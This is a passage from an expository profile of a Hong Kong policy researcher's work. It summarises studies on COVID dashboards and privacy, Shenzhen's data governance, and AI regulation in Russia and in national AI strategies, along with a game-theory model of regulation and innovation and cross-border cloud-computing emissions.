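About 74 percent of users consulted the dashboards to find and avoid risky or crowded places. Nearly half, 48 percent, wanted to know where patients lived. When Li and Yarime asked what users would be willing to give a dashboard about themselves, the answers depended greatly on the type of information:

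| Information | Users willing to provide it |
|---|---|
| Health data | 59% |
| Close contacts | 53% |
| Location | 41% |
| Contact details | 41% |
| Name | 32% |
| Identification details | 7% |
| Family information | 4% |

Li and Yarime describe the result as a free-rider problem, in which people benefit from a shared resource without contributing to it. By their count, about two thirds of the users wanted residential and location data on patients, but far fewer would provide their own. The question was hypothetical, though, and someone who has just tested positive and is worried about colleagues may answer differently. The reluctance may also be reasonable. Li and Yarime point out that publishing home addresses could expose patients to harassment, which was a real concern in Hong Kong at the time.

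When people chose a dashboard, accuracy mattered more than trust in the government. Interviewees said they would use an accurate dashboard even from a group whose politics they disliked. Trust mattered more when they considered handing over data. Among the 144 respondents who did not want the government to collect their data, about half were slightly or not at all willing to give it to the official dashboard, compared with a third for the volunteers' dashboard. The most reassuring measure for respondents was a promise to delete the data after a set time.

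The developers had a more practical complaint about the data's format. The health authorities had published case data from the beginning, but at first only as PDFs, which outside programmers had to reformat heavily before they could map anything. The authorities later switched to a plain data format.

Li and Yarime also compared how much information several cities' dashboards showed and how far they endangered privacy. Seoul's omitted patients' ages and occupations. Tokyo's gave age, gender and occupation but did not link individual patients to the municipality where they lived. Hong Kong's two local dashboards named the building where each patient lived, and the city also published the seats patients had used on public transport. One interviewee said of a detailed case that they "could easily find out who that person is".

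Totals can cause harm too. A Singapore dashboard showed that most patients were male and most were Bangladeshi. A reader could think they had been careless without knowing that many were migrant workers in crowded housing where they could not keep their distance.

The survey's sample had too few people aged 55 or over, the group most at risk from the disease, and the comparison of cities relies on the researchers' own judgement of a small selection. The weakest part is the suggestion, based on 11 interviews, that people who have lived in Western countries worry more about privacy. Li and Yarime also give another explanation. A tower block in Hong Kong may have hundreds of flats, so naming the building reveals much less than naming a suburban street in Canada with twenty houses.

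In a summary for policymakers, *Strengthening Community Resilience via Data Governance*, Li and Yarime (2022) argue that such tools can build public trust if careful rules govern them. The survey supports the need for rules better than the claim about trust, because it recorded what would reassure people but did not measure whether their trust rose after a government adopted those measures.

### Shenzhen

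Shenzhen, across the border from Hong Kong, has a large electronics industry and was one of the first Chinese cities to try to become a smart city. In *Institutional Development of Data Governance for Smart Cities in China*, Xie, Luo and Yarime (2023) used government documents, websites and interviews to examine how the city collects and shares data. They published the study in *Policy Design and Practice* the following year.

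Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data, and for what purpose. Xie and colleagues describe a decentralised system in which each organisation keeps its own database and a common platform connects them. Private firms can then build services on the platform if residents consent. Shenzhen took a more centralised approach led by the government. The city first tried to link records scattered among its departments, then began combining them with data from the rest of society. It built open data platforms with technology companies and introduced rules on security, privacy and rights over data.

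These rights are unusual, because in many places the law provides little guidance on who owns data. According to a Chinese version of Yarime's summary of the study, published by the university's institute for emerging market studies (HKUST IEMS, 2024), companies generally have the right to collect data lawfully and to own what they collect. It is uncertain whether individuals can claim a share when somebody sells data about them. Definitions of personal data also vary between laws, so a firm may not know which protections apply. Nobody has settled what the government should pay for data it obtains from other organisations.

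The English version, *Thought Leadership Brief #88* (Yarime, 2024), lists further obstacles. Firms are reluctant to exchange data because they find it hard to put a value on it. Citizens often do not know what data the city collects or why, and many may lack the skills to use the open data platforms. The most serious gap is that no well-established institution ensures that public bodies use citizens' data only to provide public services, so privacy rules depend on the self-restraint of the same government that wants to combine the data.

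Yarime recommends more participation by citizens, so that the city takes account of their preferences. He also says that researchers still need to find out how satisfied citizens are with the current rules, so the case for participation rests more on principle than on evidence of discontent. A study of one city also cannot show whether centralisation caused the problems, since firms everywhere struggle to price their data and few people anywhere read privacy notices.

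Comparisons with other cities could help with this, and Yarime has led two. In August 2021 he received HK$100,000, about US$13,000, from the ASPIRE League, an alliance of Asian science and technology universities, to study Tokyo and Hong Kong. The project covered who owns and can access city data, which technical standards apply, and what incentives people have to share data. He then led a comparison of Japan, the United States and China, funded by the Social Science Research Council. According to HKUST's research portal, this second project ran from July 2024 to March 2025 and is finished, though the university's environment division still lists it among his projects.

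### Sharing health data

Li and Yarime extended their research on personal data beyond Hong Kong with *Behavioural perspectives on personal health data sharing and app design*, an international survey published in 2025 with the UCL researchers Vivi Antonopoulou, Henry Potts and Carla-Leanne Washbourne. Washbourne works in STEaPP, so Yarime's link with the department has led to joint research as well as talks. The survey covers people's willingness to share health data and the design of the apps that collect it. Data for Policy, which runs conferences on the use of data in government, lists the paper as background reading for a public conversation with Yarime on digital innovation and sustainability.

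The way an app presents a request for data can make it more or less acceptable. The Hong Kong respondents, for example, cared about deletion dates and a stated purpose, both of which a developer can provide. Such surveys are better at finding preferences than at predicting behaviour. Many people who say they value privacy will still accept an app's terms in a few seconds if they want to use the app.

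### *Data & Policy*

The health survey appeared in *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal about the use of data in government. Yarime sits on its editorial board, whose members commission work on particular themes, give strategic advice and handle some manuscripts. He has also been the journal's guest editor for data and sustainability, with special collections on data governance for smart cities and on policies that encourage the use of data for sustainability.

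Data & Policy's *Data and sustainability* sets out the problems Yarime wanted contributors to examine. Organisations with different interests may refuse to share data that would be more useful combined. People have reason to worry about security and privacy, and about "nudging", in which a government or company uses detailed personal data to steer someone's behaviour with small prompts. Contributors could also study who owns data, how to make different databases work together, and what happens when data crosses a border. The page suggests exploring sandboxes and "living laboratories" (trials in real neighbourhoods) as policies. Yarime has set many of the same questions for undergraduates in a research project at HKUST.

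The journal also interviewed him in September 2024, under the title *Navigating Data-Driven Innovation and Policy Challenges*. According to a short summary by HKUST (2025), he discussed how new research can help with urgent policy problems and stressed that governments should make data analysis part of their decision-making. Few people in the field would disagree with that, so the themes of his special collections give a better idea of his concerns. They start from the possibility that people who hold data will not want to share it.

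Three of the studies described here, on dashboards, digital twins and health data, appeared in *Data & Policy*, which Yarime helps to edit. Academics often publish in this way, and it is acceptable as long as someone else handles the paper. According to the journal's editorial page, the editors-in-chief give final approval to every decision, and Yarime is not one of them.

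## Research on AI policy and the emissions of computing, 2022 to 2026

Yarime's main co-author on AI regulation is Gleb Papyshev, who came to HKUST as a doctoral student in 2019. Papyshev already had a degree in Japan studies from Russia and a master's from Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to his CV (Papyshev, 2023), he completed his doctorate in public policy in 2023 and stayed at HKUST as a research assistant professor in social science. The CV lists no supervisor, so Yarime's formal role in the doctorate is unclear. By then the two had published three journal articles together, first their paper on digital twins and then two on AI policy.

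Governments have two basic options for regulating AI. In command-and-control regulation, the state sets binding rules and backs them with penalties, as Japan did when it ended the mercury process. In self-regulation, an industry or firm sets and enforces its own rules.

### Russia's gift to its technology companies

Because nobody knows how AI will affect society, many governments have relied on ethical principles instead of binding rules. In *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), Papyshev and Yarime studied Russia, where companies face no penalty for ignoring the principles. They drew on 50 interviews with policymakers, academics and people from AI companies.

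They found that Russia's big technology companies had a strong influence on the policy and got concrete measures removed. The government had its own reason to agree, since it was trying to protect the local IT sector from sanctions, partly by lifting regulatory barriers for Russian firms.

Papyshev and Yarime call the outcome a "regulatory gift", by which they mean that the government relaxed the rules on purpose because it believed the public would benefit. It thought local innovation mattered more to the public than consumer protection. This differs from regulatory capture, a more familiar explanation for weak rules, in which an industry gets the regulator to serve it at the public's expense.

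The distinction between a gift and capture is slight. By their own account, the companies shaped the policy to escape oversight, as they do in capture, and it is a gift only if the government sincerely meant to serve the public. Interviews are a poor test of sincerity, since officials who had given in to lobbying would probably also say they had acted for the public.

Whatever the motive, the policy leaves room for ethics washing, in which a company advertises its principles without changing what it does. A manager at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI, has chaired the commission that implements Russia's AI code of ethics.

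In a follow-up paper, still in progress when Papyshev wrote his CV, he and Yarime used 50 interviews to explain why companies do not follow such principles voluntarily. They describe four possible motives for complying and an obstacle to each:

- Ethical conduct might be good for business, but companies often see more profit in ignoring the principles.
- Staff might want to do the right thing, but may not recognise an ethical problem.
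- A company might fear how others will react, but nobody poses a credible threat.
- It might be willing to comply, but the technology may not allow it.

Penalties would add the missing threat and make it less profitable to ignore the principles. They would do less about ignorance and would not help where a requirement is impossible to meet, so the argument for enforcement is stronger for some principles than for others.

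Papyshev and the economist Keith Chan, working without Yarime, give a harsher account of Russia's approach. They call it "fugazi regulation", meaning regulation that a government designs to have no practical effect. In this account, the government's stated and real intentions differ, which is hard to reconcile with a well-meant gift. In another paper, Papyshev found that people who work with AI, in settings from chemical plants to hospitals, develop their own informal rules. Workplaces therefore still have some rules when principles are unenforceable, but these rules protect outsiders only if the staff happen to care about those people.

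*Tech Ethics Through Trust Auditing* raises the objection that binding rules inevitably lag behind the ethical problems of the newest technology. Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021), writing in a Russian law journal, are more hopeful about ethics and see high potential in combining it with law and technical standards. Their view is compatible with the 2022 paper, which criticises ethics without law.

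Russia has kept using voluntary rules, at least in finance. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) announced an advisory code under which financial firms should tell clients when they are dealing with AI and let them refuse. The bank has since said that the market already follows the code, and it planned to collect examples of good practice in 2026. If firms comply, Papyshev and Yarime were too pessimistic, but the claim that they do comes from the regulator that wrote the code.

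### Thirty-one national strategies

In *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2023) compared 31 national AI strategies that governments published between 2017 and 2021. They found 41 strategies but excluded ten. Seven of these had no English text, including those of Brazil, Italy and Poland, and three covered more than AI, including those of France and Spain.

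They first read each strategy and marked every passage about something the government planned to do. This gave 13 functions, which they grouped into three themes:

| Theme | Functions | Countries that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Research, public-sector uses, digital infrastructure, national challenges | China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several European countries of the former Soviet bloc |
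| Control | Ethics, regulation, data, national security | Mainly EU countries, with Norway, Mexico and Uruguay |
| Promotion | Skills, support for private firms, public awareness, international cooperation, funding | UK, US, Ireland, Lithuania, India, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia |

They then ran the texts through latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. They chose three groups and matched them to the same themes. Control accounted for 39 percent of the text, development for 32 percent and promotion for 28 percent.

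A country's final score is the average of the two methods. In the reading of Lithuania's strategy, control and promotion each accounted for 40 percent of the functions. The word groups gave 29 percent for control and 35 percent for promotion. The averages are 34.5 percent for control and 37.5 percent for promotion, so Lithuania falls under promotion.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between the methods. Based on the word groups, more than 70 percent of New Zealand's strategy concerned control, yet the average placed the country under promotion. The first method records only whether a function appears, so a sentence about training counts as much as a chapter on regulation. Classifying "national security" as control is also questionable, because the theme includes investment in military AI and tools for the police, which extend a government's use of AI more than they restrain the technology.

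Other researchers have divided the state's role differently. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) also compared AI strategies in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*. Papyshev and Yarime cite an earlier analysis of 49 documents by Inga Ulnicane and colleagues, who found that governments promote AI, guard against its risks and moderate public discussion about it. The 2023 typology has no separate theme for moderating public discussion.

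The 31 strategies are statements of intent, and all came out before ChatGPT. Readers can infer little about the rules from a strategy's label. Russia's government, for example, put development first and took an active part in it, but left companies largely free to regulate themselves.

### When strict rules help consumers

The two studies describe what governments do. In *Balancing the tradeoff between regulation and innovation for artificial intelligence*, Chan, Papyshev and Yarime (2024) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study how governments should weigh AI regulation against innovation.

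Their model has a government, domestic AI companies, foreign competitors and consumers. The government decides how strict to be, companies decide how much to improve their systems and how far to exploit their users, and consumers decide how often to use each system. The model covers only commercial practices that are legal but that users would object to if they knew about them, such as a shopping site favouring its owner's products.

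"Strictness" here means the probability that consumers find out about the exploitation. In an earlier conference version of *Balancing the tradeoff*, Chan and colleagues explain that regulators can detect factory pollution fairly easily but have trouble seeing what data an AI system collects and how it uses them. Since the practices are legal, companies have more to fear from their customers' reaction than from a ban.

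If a domestic shopping app secretly ranks its own products above better ones, and shoppers could use a foreign app instead, the best policy depends on how strong the foreign app is.

If it is very strong, shoppers don't depend much on improvements to the domestic app. The main danger is that they use the foreign app too little because they do not know how the domestic one treats them. The government should be strict.

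If trade barriers keep the foreign app weak, the domestic company can win customers easily, and each improvement brings in many more. It will keep investing even when shoppers are likely to discover the rankings, so the government can again be strict without losing much innovation.

The hard case is in between, when the domestic company has to compete for customers. Strict rules may then cut its profit so much that improving the app is no longer worthwhile. Shoppers would be better protected but have a worse app, so the government may do best to overlook some of the exploitation.

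In the model, minimal regulation is never best for consumers, whatever the level of foreign competition. A government that chooses it must have another goal, such as faster innovation, higher profits for domestic companies, or consumers who merely believe they are protected. Chan and colleagues had compared policy documents and placed Russia and Britain on the relaxed side and China and the EU on the strict side. They don't claim that the model explains these choices, which may have more to do with history or politics.

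The case of the protected company is the least convincing. The conclusion that strict rules do little harm there depends on a firm with little competition innovating more. Economists have long disagreed about whether it does, and a company that wins customers without effort may see no reason to improve.

The focus on consumers also leaves out other victims. In deepfake pornography, one of the paper's examples, the person harmed is usually someone in the picture, not the user. Telling users how the system works does not help that person. The model excludes military AI and systems that the law already bans.

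By contrast, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually provide too little incentive to innovate and that overly strong regulation makes this worse. Chan and colleagues allow for that effect, but in their model it justifies lighter rules only at intermediate levels of competition, while Bryan and Teodoridis treat it as a more general problem.

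*AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*, a later paper by Papyshev and Chan, models EU regulators who want to protect local firms' market share without losing access to the best foreign AI. In this model, strict rules make sense only if they burden foreign firms more than local ones and the foreign lead is significant but not overwhelming. This nearly reverses the pattern in the 2024 model, which favours leniency in roughly that middle range. The two can both be right, because the government in the 2024 model is trying to help consumers rather than its own companies. A policymaker who uses either result therefore has to be clear about the goal.

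*AI regulation*, an article on competition and regulatory capture, describes how governments use their rules to compete with one another and how companies try to influence those rules. The 2024 model leaves out both. The Russian interviews contain many examples of companies trying to influence the rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) appears to use the 2024 result, along with the Porter hypothesis, to argue that countries can stay competitive without giving up regulation. It relies on the finding about high foreign competition, which concerns foreign products competing for a country's own consumers, not a race between governments to build the most powerful AI.

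In its summary of the 2024 article, HKUST recommends that governments adjust how strictly they regulate according to the level of foreign competition, and regularly assess the effects. Like Yarime's earlier advice on chlorine, this leaves companies less certain about future rules. A government may also struggle to tell whether competition is "intermediate" or "high".

### Facial recognition, public services and AI risk

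Yarime has also written about particular uses of AI. In a 2023 article, Zhizhao Li, Yuqing Guo, Yarime and Xun Wu examined facial recognition in China as a case of adaptive governance, in which a government revises its rules as it learns more about a technology. In a 2024 handbook chapter with Naomi Aoki and Melvin Tay, Yarime reviewed research on what makes AI trustworthy when public bodies use it and set out questions for further work. The 2024 model depends on the threat of losing customers, which is much weaker in public services because citizens usually cannot stop dealing with a tax office, for example.

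HKUST lists policy and governance for AI among his research interests. Neither his HKUST profiles nor the abstracts of these papers on AI regulation include his views on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, or which AI laws Japan, China or Hong Kong should adopt. He may have discussed these subjects in talks or interviews. He, Chan and Papyshev classify China as a strict regulator, which describes its rules without endorsing them. The harms these papers discuss are mostly hidden exploitation and weak consumer protection.

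### Who is responsible for the cloud's emissions?

AI and other online services run in data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Yarime has studied this with Ian Varela Soares of HKUST and Magdalena Klemun, now at Johns Hopkins University. Their first article, in 2024, compared how Singapore, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, the United States and Britain weigh the growth of data centres against environmental damage. The two conflict most where land or electricity is scarce. Singapore, for example, largely stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting proposals again in 2022.

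In a 2025 article, the three examined why estimates of these emissions, which regulation depends on, are inaccurate. They compared location-based estimates, which assign emissions to the country where the data centre stands, with use-based estimates, which start from the people and firms that use the service. If a company in Munich stores its files in Dublin, a location-based estimate assigns the emissions to Ireland and a use-based estimate assigns them to Germany.

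The use-based approach needs data that are hard to get. Cloud companies do not disclose where their customers are, and they constantly move work between data centres. The electricity needed for each terabyte of data also changes quickly. Soares, Furberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating cross-border cloud computing emissions* that it fell by 70 percent in Dutch data centres between 2017 and 2022. A Dutch estimate for 2022 that used the 2017 figure would therefore be more than three times the correct value. In Ireland, where the fall was only 10 percent, the same mistake would make the estimate about 11 percent too high.

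For the 2026 study, Soares, Klemun and Yarime worked with three researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. They divided cloud activity in the EU's three largest data-centre hubs into exports, imports and services provided and used in the same country. They lacked data on the actual flows, so they used trade between countries as a proxy. They then calculated the electricity that data centres and telecommunications networks used and the emissions from generating it.

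| | Germany | Ireland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pattern | About 75% domestic | About 85% serves users abroad | More balanced |
| Cross-border position | Net importer from 2018 | Large exporter | Net exporter, growing from 2021 |
| Fall in data-centre electricity per terabyte, 2017 to 2022 | 60% | 10% | 70% |

By 2022 the cloud accounted for 19 to 22 percent of the electricity that data centres and networks used in these countries. Personal use had about five times the impact of business use. In Germany the cloud's share of national electricity use had risen by about 250 percent since 2017 but was still just over 1 percent.

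Germany's position is surprising because it has more data-centre capacity than any other EU country. It had a small export surplus in 2017, but domestic demand then grew faster than capacity. Ireland has the opposite problem because it hosts large data centres for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and its official inventory includes emissions from services that people elsewhere use. Soares and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will take 28 percent of Ireland's electricity by 2030.

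They want to keep the official method and publish the second figure beside it. They suggest that host countries place extra obligations on data centres above a threshold such as 50 megawatts, rather than charge foreign users directly, because nobody outside the cloud companies can reliably identify those users. Operators could have to help pay for the grid, invest in local renewable power and report their electricity use each year. Some of that cost would probably reach foreign customers through prices, without the government having to know who they are.

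The trade proxy is the main weakness. Multinational companies book large revenues in Ireland for tax reasons, so trade figures could overstate how much computing the country exports. The estimates also leave out emissions from making the servers and building the data centres, which may be a substantial share of the total. They end in 2022, before generative AI became a major reason to build more data centres.

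### Scientific advice and radical clean technology

Two other papers from 2026 return to Yarime's earlier interests. In 2010 he had mapped which countries' researchers write together, and he later reviewed a draft for the IPCC and served on an expert group at IPBES. *Structure of Scientific Knowledge Flows to Intergovernmental Organizations*, written with Kimitaka Asatani and four others and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examines how research reaches such intergovernmental bodies. A 2025 preprint on the same subject, *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, focuses on individual scientists. Their influence matters for policy because a body that hears mainly from a few well-connected researchers may miss good evidence from others. The second 2026 paper, written with Shaleen Khanal, examines how relations between two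 countries affect whether their researchers collaborate.

The other paper, in *Research Policy*, addresses the question from his doctoral thesis. HKUST lists it as *Directing environmental innovation toward radical clean technologies for sustainable transitions*, with Sebastian Gebhardt and Yun Hou as co-authors. They compare command-and-control rules with market-based policies, such as a tax on each tonne of pollution or permits that firms can trade.

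A "radical" clean technology replaces the polluting process, as the membrane process did in chlorine production, whereas an incremental one makes the old process somewhat cleaner. The main advantage of a tax is that it lets each firm find the cheapest way to cut pollution, but that may be a better filter on an old plant. A ban on the old process prevents this, but it risks pushing firms into a hasty choice, as happened with Japan's diaphragm plants.
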